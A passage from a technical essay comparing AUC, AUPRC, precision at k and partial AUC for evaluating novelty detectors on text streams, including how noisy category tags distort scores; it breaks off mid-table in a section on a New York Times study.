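The factor (1 − π) and the share F(t) both depend on how common novel documents are. If we replace each of the seven non-novel documents in the example with ten copies that have the same score, the base rate falls from 30% to 4%, but the detector is no better or worse at telling the two groups apart. The novel documents are then at ranks 1, 22 and 33.

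The AUC is still 0.76, since the novel document ranks higher in 160 of 210 pairs instead of 16 of 21. The precision values at the novel documents are now 1, 2/22 and 3/33, so the average precision falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

Copying can change which detector has the higher average precision. Suppose detector A puts the novel documents at ranks 1, 5 and 6, and detector B puts them at ranks 2, 3 and 4. B's average precision is slightly higher, 0.64 against 0.63. After the copying, A's is higher, 0.38 against 0.16, because B now has ten irrelevant documents at the top of its list. The AUC is 0.71 for A and 0.86 for B both before and after the copying.

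Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) studied these effects more systematically in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. They considered detectors that give only a yes or no, and described each by the share of anomalies and the share of normal items it classifies correctly. They then calculated several measures for all combinations of the two shares. When they reduced the anomalies from 50% to 5% of the data, AUC did not change for any combination, but AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 for most and by up to 0.4 for some.

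They also scored random predictions 100 times at each of several ratios, from 99 anomalies per normal item to 99 normal items per anomaly. The average AUC stayed at about 0.5. The average AUPRC followed the share of anomalies, so random guessing scores about 0.90 in a common image test where 90% of the items are anomalies. In the text benchmarks described earlier, a random ranking likewise has an AUPRC of about 0.03 with 3% anomalies and about 0.63 with 62.5% negative film reviews.

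One result counts against AUC, which varied a lot for random predictions at the most extreme class ratios. Its upward deviation averaged about 0.25, so a lucky run could easily score 0.75, while the upward deviations of AUPRC reached only about 0.10. The number of positives explains this better than the imbalance, which is what Hermary and colleagues relate it to. With one positive among 100 items, the AUC of a random ranking is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives an average upward deviation of exactly 0.25. With 100 positives among 10,000 items, the ratio is the same, but the AUC would rarely be more than 0.06 away from 0.5.

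AUPRC depends partly on the base rate, which the evaluator chooses in a test with injected novelty. Under the normal-speed schedule from the previous section, the planted topic grows from 8 articles a month, five months before the midpoint, to 99 a month, ten months after it. In a stream with 2,000 other articles per month, the AUPRC of a random ranking would rise from about 0.004 to about 0.047 over this period. A chart of monthly AUPRC could therefore show a twelvefold improvement for a detector with no skill. Comparing the AUPRC of a rare topic with that of a common one is misleading for the same reason.

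AUC avoids this problem only if the scores stay the same. Adding documents to a planted topic may also change their scores, for example because the documents become each other's nearest neighbours. This is why AUC fell when Han and colleagues copied the anomalies in their datasets.

### The case for precision and recall

A low false-positive rate can still mean a large number of false positives. If 10,000 documents are not novel, a rate of 1% means 100 false alarms, perhaps to find five novel documents. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) makes this argument with a cancer detection dataset. Two algorithms looked about equally good, and close to ideal, on an ROC curve. The precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and that both could improve a lot.

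They also proved that, on a given dataset, one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross.

When the curves cross, the ranking with the higher AUC can have a much lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Two simple rankings nearly reproduce these figures. The first has ten positives at the very top and the other ten spread evenly over the next 1,510 documents. The second has all 20 spread evenly over the first 520 documents. Someone who reads ten documents finds ten positives with the first ranking and probably none with the second, while someone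 who reads 520 finds about 13 with the first and all 20 with the second. Which ranking is better depends on how far down the list people will read.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both have an AUC of 0.8. One, which they call good at early retrieval, gives most negatives low scores and spreads the positives evenly over the whole range. The other is poor at early retrieval because it gives most positives high scores but spreads the negatives evenly, so many negatives are at the top as well. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, their score distributions imply the following results:

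| Positives found | Good early retrieval: false positives | Precision | Poor early retrieval: false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 99% | 260 | 28% |
| 50% | 625 | 44% | 1,591 | 24% |
| 90% | 6,561 | 12% | 4,377 | 17% |

The first classifier is clearly better for someone who wants a short list of good leads, which the AUPRC shows but the AUC doesn't. The order is reversed in the bottom row, so the second is better for someone who has to find nearly everything.

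The choice of measure can matter with real data too. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared five programs that search for microRNA genes, on a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. Both AUPRC values are small but well above the roughly 0.008 that a random ranking would score.

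Later work on predicting missing links in networks reached a similar conclusion. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found that AUC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently on many networks when there were ten negatives for every positive. It recommends AUPRC as the first choice for imbalanced tests.

### Objections to a general rule

Many researchers have concluded from results like these that AUPRC is better than AUC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues disagree, arguing that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, and that rarity alone doesn't determine this.

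Their main argument concerns small corrections to a ranking. Suppose a novel document is directly below one that isn't novel, and we swap the two. According to their second theorem, the swap raises AUC by the same amount wherever it happens, but raises AUPRC more if it happens nearer the top. In the ten-document example, moving the novel document at rank 4 up to rank 3 raises AUC from 0.76 to 0.81, and so does moving the one at rank 6 up to rank 5. Average precision rises to 0.72 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

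AUPRC usually rewards improvements near the top of the list more, but there are exceptions. Suppose there are eight documents and the novel ones are at ranks 5, 6 and 8. Moving the document at rank 5 up one place raises the average precision from 0.303 to 0.319, but moving the one at rank 8 up one place raises it to 0.321. Exceptions like this can occur when documents that aren't novel fill the top of the list, so they mostly affect poor detectors.

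McDermott and colleagues also respond to the usual reasons for the rule, which are still common in recent papers:

- *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) prefers AUPRC for imbalanced data because precision doesn't include true negatives. But both areas are averages based on the false-positive rate. In a test set with a fixed number of negatives, anyone who knows the number of false positives also knows the number of true negatives.
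- *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, warns that the many normal items may dominate AUC, while AUPRC focuses on the rare class. The formulas above don't support this, since both take an average over the positives. What AUPRC emphasises is the top of the ranking.
- *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the point that a low false-positive rate can hide many false positives. This is a fair warning to someone who reads an AUC of 0.95 as a promise of few false alarms. But when we compare detectors, what matters is their order, and a measure isn't better just because its values are lower.

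To find out how the rule spread, they searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models to select candidates and then checking these by hand. They found 424 papers that made the claim, of which 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. The papers most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who prefer precision-recall curves for rare positives but never say that the area under them is the better summary. The distinction matters because the area combines all the trade-offs between precision and recall that the curve shows, using fixed weights that may not suit the user.

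AUPRC can also favour some groups of documents over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% positives in one and 1% in the other, and improved the rankings in small steps. When they chose the steps that raised AUPRC most, the group with 5% positives gained much more than the other, whose ranking got worse in one version. When they chose steps by AUC, both groups improved about equally. On real data, the results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives, but the effect grew as the shares moved apart. If a company gets mail in two languages and a new complaint is much more common in one of them, a detector chosen by AUPRC might work well mainly for that language.

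They recommend AUC when nobody knows how people will use the detector, or when missing a positive is very harmful, and AUPRC when false positives do more harm. This advice is weakest when the use is unknown, because giving every part of the ranking the same weight is also an assumption, and often an unrealistic one for news or customer mail. Nobody will read half of 10,000 documents, yet the order of the lower half still affects AUC.

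### Precision at k and partial AUC

Two other measures evaluate only the top of the list. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked documents that are novel. In the ten-document example, precision at 5 is 2/5 before the copying and 1/5 after it, so this measure depends on the base rate, as AUPRC does.

Precision at a fixed cutoff also has a ceiling. If an analyst reads 20 articles per month but only 8 novel ones appear, precision at 20 can't exceed 0.40. *VAE-Inf* avoids this by flagging as many items as there are positives, for example the top 0.17% in a credit card fraud dataset. Precision and recall are then equal, and a perfect detector scores 1. This works for a labelled test set, but in a live stream nobody knows the number of positives in advance.

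Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate α, usually divided by α so that a perfect detector scores 1:

AUC@α = (1/α) × area under the ROC curve from 0 to α.

With α = 2/7, the ten-document example has a partial AUC of 0.33, because the detector finds one of the three novel documents before the second false positive. Duplicating the non-novel documents doesn't change this, since partial AUC, like full AUC, depends only on the true and false positive rates. A random ranking has a partial AUC of α/2, rather than the 0.5 expected for full AUC, so 0.33 is well above chance (0.14) here. At α = 0.05, the chance level is 0.025.

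Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice. They left AUPRC out of their experiments because its value changes with the share of anomalies, which varied between their datasets and which users often don't know. They also excluded it because the curve has few points when there are few anomalies, and drawing straight lines between them gives wrong results. In an example from Davis and Goadrich, the correct area is 0.031, but the straight-line method gives 0.50. Average precision avoids this error because it does not interpolate.

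The experiments used four common detection methods with various settings, on up to 172 test problems made from 36 public datasets. For each problem, Škvára and colleagues picked the best detector by one measure and calculated how much a user would lose on another measure. The table compares selection by full AUC and by partial AUC with α = 0.05. "Clean" means that the training data contained no anomalies, and "contaminated" means that 5% were anomalies. For precision, they removed anomalies until they made up the stated percentage of items, then flagged the same percentage of items.

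| What the user needs | Clean: loss with AUC | Clean: loss with partial AUC | Contaminated: loss with AUC | Contaminated: loss with partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Precision in the top 1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 5% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

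Partial AUC was better in every row, especially when the data were contaminated and the limits on false alarms were strict. Forgotten tags contaminate a novelty detector's reference period in the same way.

Škvára and colleagues conclude that AUC seems to be the worst of the measures they studied, but their own results are less unfavorable to it. With clean data, choosing by recall at a false-positive rate of 5% led to a larger average loss than choosing by AUC (4.3% against 3.5%). Most of the losses from using AUC were small, and the average order of the four methods was the same under nearly all the measures. AUC therefore usually identifies the same winner over many datasets, though it is less reliable on a single one. Its rank correlation with precision in the top 1% was only 0.63.

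The experiment probably also makes measures that focus on the top-ranked documents look better than they would be in practice. To isolate the effect of the measure, Škvára and colleagues chose detectors on the same test data that they used to calculate the losses. An evaluator normally has to choose a detector on one sample without knowing whether the result will carry over to the next. If the measure depends on only a few documents at the top, the evaluator is more likely to pick a detector that was lucky on the first sample. Škvára and colleagues noticed this problem with precision in the top 1%, which gave noisy estimates.

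The choice of test anomalies can matter more than the choice of measure. When Škvára and colleagues selected detectors by precision in the top 5% for one class of anomalies and then applied them to other classes, the average loss on that measure was 4.3%, about twice the loss from using AUC instead of precision on the right class. In one medical dataset, one setting of a method gave an AUC of 0.87 for one class of anomalies and 0.02 for another, while a different setting gave 0.74 and 0.99. An evaluator with time for only one improvement would often do better to plant a few more topics than to refine the measure.

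### Which measure to use

AUC is a reasonable main measure for comparing detectors when nobody knows how common new topics will be, because its value doesn't depend directly on how many documents the evaluator planted. Evaluators should also report a partial AUC, since detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at the top of the list, and draw the ROC curves. If one detector's curve is never below the others, that detector is best whether measured by AUC, partial AUC or AUPRC.

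The limit α should reflect how much people can read. In a stream with 2,000 other articles per month, α = 0.05 allows 100 false positives. For an analyst who reads only 20 articles, 0.01 is more suitable. The evaluator should fix the limit before looking at the results, since otherwise they could easily choose a value that favours a preferred detector.

Precision at k is the most direct measure when the aim is to fill a reading list of fixed length. For the analyst with 20 articles per month, a value of 0.25 means five useful articles and fifteen false alarms. The test stream must contain about as many novel documents as the real one, or the number will be misleading. For an emerging topic, this means calculating precision at k separately for each month and comparing it with the highest value possible in that month. AUPRC is a sensible alternative when the length of the list is uncertain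 but false alarms near the top are the main concern. Reports of AUPRC should include the base rate, because a value of 0.10 is excellent if 1 document in 100 is novel but no better than chance if 1 in 10 is.

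## What wrong and missing tags do to the score

The comparison of measures so far has assumed that the labels are correct. When category tags are used as labels for novelty, some tagged documents are not novel and some novel documents have no tag. Christophe and colleagues gave this weakness as one reason for reporting AUC. It is a fairly good reason if the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, although precision then has much the same advantage. If the mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of documents, a perfect detector can score worse than a poor one.

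### Four kinds of pairs

The true AUC is the chance that a random novel document scores above a random document that is not novel. The tags let the evaluator calculate only the observed AUC, which is the chance that a random tagged document scores above a random untagged one. Let a be the share of tagged documents that are truly novel, and b the share of untagged documents that are truly novel. Perfect tags would give a = 1 and b = 0.

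Suppose the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether a document is truly novel. Then novel documents with a tag have the same range of scores as novel documents without one, and the same goes for the other documents. Each pair of a tagged and an untagged document belongs to one of four kinds:

| Tagged document | Untagged document | Share of pairs | Chance that the tagged one scores higher |
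|---|---|---|---|
| novel | other | a(1 − b) | true AUC |
| novel | novel | ab | 1/2 |
| other | other | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| other | novel | (1 − a)b | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUC = (a − b) × true AUC + (1 − a + b)/2.

The same formula is easier to remember in terms of distance from chance: observed AUC − 0.5 = (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

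*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this result by writing AUC as an average of error rates over many thresholds. The argument from pairs is closer to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019), a paper on which training objectives tolerate noisy labels. In that paper's version, the unwanted pairs add only a constant if the scores for a pair and its reverse always have the same sum. AUC meets this condition because it counts a pair as 1 in the right order and 0 in the wrong order, so the sum is always 1. Many common training objectives don't meet it, so using them with noisy labels may produce a different ranking.

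Suppose 70% of the tagged documents and 5% of the untagged ones are novel, so that a = 0.7 and b = 0.05. The formula becomes 0.65 × true AUC + 0.175. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 then has an observed AUC of 0.76, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 has an observed AUC of 0.695. The better detector is still ahead, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.065. A perfect detector would have an observed AUC of 0.825.

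Sampling error doesn't shrink along with the gap, so the evaluator needs at least 1/0.65², or about 2.4, times as many documents to tell the two detectors apart with the same confidence.

As long as a is greater than b, class-conditional noise moves every score towards 0.5 but, apart from sampling error, never past it. Such noise therefore can't explain why the nearest-neighbour detector scores below 0.5 for football (0.26), which the next section discusses.

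The ranking of detectors is reliable only when they are all scored on the same documents with the same tags. Archivists may tag one subject carefully and another carelessly. A detector with a true AUC of 0.85 on both subjects would score 0.815 where a − b is 0.9 and 0.675 where it is 0.5. A difference in score between two subjects may therefore be due to the tagging alone.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) use the formula in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* to test methods that estimate the best AUC any model could reach on a dataset. That value is unknown for real data, so they replace some labels with random ones and check whether the estimates fall as the formula predicts. For example, if 20% of the labels are replaced with random labels drawn at the original base rate, a best possible AUC of 0.90 should fall to 0.82.

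### Wrong tags matter more than missing ones

An archivist's mistakes are more natural to think about than a and b. Menon and colleagues give the conversion between them, which also depends on the base rate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents are novel and a detector has a true AUC of 0.90.

| The archivist's mistakes | a | b | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Misses 20% of the novel documents | 1 | 0.004 | 0.898 |
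| Tags 1% of the other documents | 0.67 | 0 | 0.768 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.004 | 0.746 |

Missing tags have almost no effect on the AUC because the 40 missed documents are mixed in with 9,800 others. Wrong tags lower it much more, even at a rate of 1%, because they add 98 documents to only 200 correctly tagged ones. If the archivist missed half of the novel documents and made no other mistake, the observed AUC would still be 0.896, although it would have more sampling error because there would be fewer positives.

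An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the tagged documents first, because there are few of them and removing wrong tags directly raises *a*. This advice assumes that novel documents are rare and that the untagged ones are typical of novel documents, though they may not be typical.

### Correcting the score

The formula also works backwards. If tags are missing but never wrong, a equals 1 and

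true AUC = (observed AUC − b/2) / (1 − b).

With b = 0.05, an observed AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.90. This correction comes from *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017). In positive-unlabeled data, some positives have labels and everything else is unknown. The paper also covers wrong tags, where the true AUC is found by subtracting (1 − a + b)/2 from the observed AUC and dividing the result by a − b.

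Someone has to know a and b, but Menon and colleagues point out that these values can't be determined from the scores and tags without further assumptions. An observed AUC of 0.76 could come from a good detector with poor tags or a mediocre detector with perfect tags.

Jain and colleagues tested the correction on twelve public datasets by hiding most of the labels and, in some runs, adding wrong ones. With the real values of a and b, the corrected AUC was very close to the true one. They also estimated a and b with an algorithm, and conclude that the corrected scores were uniformly more accurate than the raw ones. Their figures for one dataset, Bank, don't support this. With no wrong labels, the raw score was 0.842 and the true AUC was 0.884, an error of 0.042. Correction with the real values reduced the average error to 0.007, but correction with estimated values increased it to 0.088 or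 0.115, depending on the method.

Reading a random sample of documents is a more reliable way to estimate a and b, if people can agree on what is novel. It still leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose annotators read 100 tagged documents and judge 70 novel. The 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. With b = 0.05, an observed AUC of 0.76 then corresponds to a true AUC between about 0.85 and 0.96.

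Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, estimate whole curves instead of one number. They assume that the tagged documents are a random sample of the novel ones, so the untagged novel documents should be spread over the ranking in the same way. An evaluator who knows how many untagged documents are novel can estimate how many to expect above each rank and stop counting them as false alarms. A confidence interval for the spread gives upper and lower bounds for each curve. In a test on forest data, they kept the labels of 1,000 of 20,000 positives and hid the rest among 20,000 negatives. Given the correct share of hidden positives, the bounds stayed close to the true ROC and precision-recall curves. The precision-recall bounds were wider and more sensitive to errors in that share.

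They also warn that the assumed share of hidden positives can change which of two models has the higher AUC. In their example, the second model leads by 0.732 to 0.725 if the share is 0, but the first leads by 0.755 to 0.747 if it is 0.1. This conflicts with the linear formula, which would keep the order and turn 0.732 and 0.725 into 0.758 and 0.750. Their correction to the false-positive rate at a given rank matches Jain and colleagues', and averaging it over the ranking gives the linear formula, so the random-sample assumption alone can't explain the reversal. It may come from their own special rules for cases where the ranking has no room for the expected number of hidden positives.

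### Precision keeps its order too

Menon and colleagues present evidence that AUC and the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, are essentially the only measures that tolerate unknown noise in this way. Their claim is about finding the best classifier from noisy labels when the amount of noise and the base rate could be anything, so it doesn't imply that evaluators with weak labels have to use AUC. They prove, for example, that only the balanced error has a best threshold that can always be found without knowing the amount of noise or the base rate. They also mention exceptions for special kinds of noise. For instance, the ordinary error rate also works if both classes are mislabelled at the same rate.

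Comparing two finished detectors on one test set is an easier problem, because both face the same noise. Let s be the share of novel documents that carry the tag, and w the share of other documents that carry it by mistake. If a detector flags a set of documents with true precision p, the expected share of tagged documents among them is

observed precision = s × p + w × (1 − p) = w + (s − w) × p.

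This is also a straight line, and it rises with p whenever s > w, or equivalently, a > b.

If 100 of 1,000 documents have the tag, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.05 as before, then 70 novel documents have the tag and 45 don't, so s is 70/115, or 0.61. Of the 885 documents that aren't novel, 30 have the tag, so w is 0.034. If one detector's top 50 contains 40 novel documents and another's contains 30, their true precisions are 0.80 and 0.60. Their expected observed precisions are 0.49 and 0.38, so the better detector should still score higher. The conversion formula of Jain and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because in that formula true precision rises with observed precision.

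AUC is more stable than precision at 50 because it uses every tagged document, while precision at 50 depends on the tags of only 50. In the example, if the two lists have no documents in common, the worse detector would score higher on precision at 50 about one time in twelve just because of which documents the archivist happened to tag.

Partial AUC, the second measure recommended in the previous section, also keeps detectors in the same order if b = 0. If b is greater than 0, the same limit on the observed false-positive rate corresponds to slightly different limits on the actual rate for different detectors. This matters little as long as b is much smaller than the limit.

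AUPRC is different because it averages precision over the ranks of the tagged documents, and some of those shouldn't have the tag. In a large collection, class-conditional noise gives

observed AUPRC = w + (s − w) × [a × true AUPRC + (1 − a) × M],

where M is the average true precision at the ranks of the documents that are not novel. If tags are only missing, a equals 1, M drops out and the order survives. If some tags are wrong, M can favour a different detector.

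Suppose there are 1,000 novel documents and 9,000 others. Detector A puts 500 novel documents at the top and spreads the other 500 evenly over the rest of the list. Detector B spreads all 1,000 evenly over the first 1,700 places. The true AUPRC is 0.60 for A and 0.59 for B. If the archivist tags all the novel documents as novel and, by mistake, a random 1,000 of the others too, the observed AUPRC is 0.47 for A and 0.48 for B. The order reverses because the wrongly tagged documents lie mostly in the middle and lower parts of the list, where B has the higher precision.

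In experiments by Jain and colleagues, uncorrected AUPRC was also much further from its true value than uncorrected AUC was, partly because precision depends on how many of the positives have labels.

### When mistakes depend on content

All these results assume that tagging mistakes are random among novel documents, but often they aren't. An archivist chooses from an existing list of subjects, so an article about something new may get no suitable tag until someone adds one. The documents without a suitable tag would then be the earliest and strangest ones, which a good detector ranks highest.

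For example, a set of ten documents might contain three that are novel and tagged, two that are novel but untagged, and five that are neither. A perfect detector ranks the five novel documents first, in any order.

| Order of the ranking | True AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 untagged novel, 3 tagged novel, 5 other | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 3 tagged novel, 2 untagged novel, 5 other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 tagged novel, 5 other, 2 untagged novel | 0.6 | 1.0 |

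In the first row, each tagged document scores above five of the seven untagged ones, which gives 15 of 21 pairs. The detector in the third row misses two of the five novel documents completely but gets a perfect score, because those two are exactly the ones missing tags. The formula predicts 0.86 for a perfect detector and 0.57 for the one in the third row. No correction based on a and b can fix this, because both have the same values in every row.

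The case in the third row is a realistic danger when the labels and the detector rely on the same evidence. If a keyword search assigns the tags, a detector that reacts to those keywords will score higher than one that also recognises the topic when it is described in other words.

### Familiar objects in "unfamiliar" pictures

Image recognition provides a well-documented case. ImageNet-1K is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers often test whether OOD detectors can separate its images from images of anything else. They take those other images from collections whose labels supposedly don't overlap with the 1,000 classes, and membership in such a collection serves as the tag.

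For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets. Leaving out unclear cases, they found an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the Places images and 57.0% of the Species images, but in only 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O, which human labellers had screened. Some overlaps came from naming, such as Places' "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". Others were accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky".

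These mistakes lower the scores of good detectors. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong model recognised a roadside pole, which is one of the 1,000 classes, and treated the image as familiar. The test counted this as an error. A weaker model didn't recognise the pole, was unsure about the image and got credit for detecting it as novel.

Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of real ImageNet images, then counted how many of the supposedly unfamiliar images it also accepted. Removing the mislabelled images from the Species sample lowered this error rate by 25.6 percentage points for a simple detector based on the model's confidence and by 33.2 points for one based on distance from known classes. On Places, the rate fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. On both datasets, the mislabelled images had made the difference between the detectors look smaller.

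Random noise would also shrink differences, so this alone doesn't prove that the mistakes depend on content. A recent score on Places is better evidence. With a = 0.405 and b close to 0, the formula limits even a perfect detector to an AUC of about 0.70. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) reported an AUC of 0.946 on Places for a strong current model with the best of 21 detection methods. To reach that score, the mislabelled images must score as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet images in at least 91% of comparisons. This is plausible, since a picture with a pole in the background looks very different from a photograph of a pole. The result also shows that the label "in-distribution" covers images that a detector might reasonably score as unfamiliar.

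Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake, unfamiliar images inside ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 images of the validation set and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these independently, using an AI-written description, reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labeled "electric ray". Another 962 contained a valid class, and the annotators couldn't decide on the other 980. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as belonging to no class, they confirmed only 205.

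The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so they have little effect on most scores. But they are far from a random sample of unfamiliar images. The same model reached an AUC of 0.974 on cleaned versions of the older test sets but only 0.842 on these images, again with the best of the 21 methods for each. The images were probably mislabeled because they look so much like a known class, and detectors find them difficult for the same reason. Forgotten tags in a newspaper archive could be similar, because an archivist and a detector may both overlook a topic that an article mentions only in passing.

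### Skipping documents that nobody judged

One remedy is to stop treating untagged documents as old. Search engine researchers have a similar problem, because nobody can read a whole collection and mark every relevant document. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, showed that the usual measures were not robust when many judgments were missing. They proposed a measure, known as bpref, that uses only judged documents. For novelty, it would work as follows. Let R be the number of documents judged novel. For each of them, count how many of the R highest-ranked documents judged not novel rank above it, divide by R, and subtract the result from 1. Then take the average:

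bpref = (1/R) × sum of [1 − (judged non-novel documents ranked above it) / R].

In the earlier ten-document example, with novel documents at ranks 1, 4 and 6 and everything judged, the three terms are 1, 1/3 and 0, so bpref, their mean, is 0.44. Like AUC, bpref counts correctly ordered pairs, but it ignores non-novel documents far down the list. Buckley and Voorhees found that it agreed closely with existing measures when the judgments were complete and was more robust than they were when judgments were missing.

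If people have judged the five "other" documents in the table on content-dependent mistakes but not the two untagged novel ones, bpref skips those two. The perfect detector in the first row then gets 1.0 instead of 0.71, because it is no longer wrongly penalised for ranking them highly. The poor detector in the third row also gets 1.0, because bpref doesn't penalise it for missing the two unjudged documents.

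Bpref also requires documents that someone has judged to be old, which category tags don't supply. The evaluator could have people read a random sample of the untagged documents and calculate either bpref or an ordinary AUC from the judged ones. The sample should be random because a biased choice of documents can favour some systems. In search evaluation, the judged documents are usually the top results of the systems that took part, which puts a later, different system at a disadvantage. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) tried to offset this bias by automatically building a less biased set of judgments from the original ones. Their method was more accurate than measures such as bpref, especially when the judgments were numerous but strongly biased against some systems.

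### Letting later events supply the labels

Another remedy is to wait and see which documents end up in a new topic. Zve and colleagues did this with French news about hydrogen and climate change. Each day, their program grouped all the articles published so far into topics and matched the topics with those of the previous day. An article counted as positive if it belonged to no topic when it appeared and later joined one that hadn't existed then. This avoids the archivist's mistakes but introduces the grouping program's, which depend on the embedding model.

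To reduce these, they required a minimum number, k, of their eleven embedding models to agree. A positive article needed at least k models to call it an outlier on publication and at least k to call it an early member of a new topic. A negative article also had to be an outlier for at least k models, but no model at all could call it an early member. They dropped everything in between. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels from information available on the day of publication, and measured its success with the F-measure, or F1. The results for the hydrogen articles were:

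| Models that must agree | Articles kept | Positives | F1 of the classifier | F1 if every article is called positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,235 | 544 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 773 | 276 | 0.811 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 508 | 150 | 0.895 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 337 | 83 | 0.912 | 0.395 |

For climate news, F1 rose from 0.778 on all 1,941 eligible articles to 0.969 on the 398 that remained when six models had to agree. Zve and colleagues consider this consistent with less noise in the labels, which is plausible because an error by a single model no longer decides the label. The last column also suggests the improvement is real, because the task gets harder for a classifier that only guesses.

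But the set of articles changes along with the labels. At k = 4, nearly three-quarters of the hydrogen articles are gone, including every article that only one, two or three models classified as an early member of a new topic. Many of these borderline articles are probably hard to classify, so F1 could rise without them even if every label had been right from the start.

The classifier also relies on the eleven embedding models that produced the labels. Its most useful inputs, an article's distance from existing topics and the sparseness of its surroundings, combine values from those models. An article that all the models place far from everything else is therefore likely to have both a clear label and extreme input values. Without these inputs, F1 on the hydrogen articles at k = 4 drops from 0.912 to 0.385, slightly below the score from calling every article positive. The text and social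 media data thus provide almost no independent confirmation.

The F1 scores in the table are high partly because cross-validation lets the classifier learn from articles published after the ones it is tested on. When Zve and colleagues trained it only on earlier articles, F1 was 0.76 for hydrogen at k = 4 and 0.80 for climate at k = 6. Both are still far above the 0.29 and 0.14 obtained by calling every article positive.

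Two changes to the experiment would separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of easier cases. The first is to keep the test articles fixed, including the disputed ones, and have people label them, which Zve and colleagues say is still needed. The second is to train one classifier on all the labels and another only on those with high agreement. If the second classifier did better on the same test articles, that would be good evidence that agreement makes the labels cleaner. For now, about 0.77 is a better guide to performance on a live stream than a figure above 0.90, because nobody can leave out the disputed articles on the day they appear.

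## How to read the scores: five detectors on New York Times articles

In their 2019 study, Christophe and colleagues tested five detectors on simulated streams and on ten withheld New York Times topics. Detectors have improved since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But 23 of the 50 newspaper scores are below 0.5, some of them far below, and that pattern is worth recognising in any table of AUCs.

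### The five detectors

- TF-IDF neighbours is the nearest-neighbour detector described in the first section.
- The burstiness score measures how suddenly a word's use rises from day to day. A document's score combines the scores of its words.
- Document frequency also searches for nearest neighbours, but represents each document by how many documents contain its words.
- Online LDA is a topic model that updates its topics every day. It considers a topic new if its word probabilities differ strongly from those of earlier topics, and flags the documents that belong most to it.
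- TopicSketch, which also appeared in the 2021 study, raises alerts for words whose frequency changes unusually fast. It flags the documents behind the alert and earlier ones that contain the word.

Only the first detector was designed to pick out new documents. Christophe and colleagues adapted the other four, which look for new words, and concede that their adaptations may not be the best. A low score for one of these four is therefore weak evidence that it is bad at finding new words.

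### Results on simulated streams

The simulated streams included a task for words and one for documents. In the word task, the detectors had to find the new topic's 100 most probable words. TopicSketch did best in all nine time patterns, with a recall of 0.10 to 0.11, while no other method exceeded 0.011. Its precision ranged from 0.24 in a cyclical pattern to 0.76 in a sudden event. It therefore found about 11 of the 100 words in every pattern, along with roughly 34 wrong ones when precision was lowest and 3 or 4 when it was highest.

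In the second task, the detectors had to find the new topic's documents. The ranges in the table cover the three patterns of each type.

| Time pattern | TF-IDF: precision | TF-IDF: recall | Burstiness: precision | Burstiness: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
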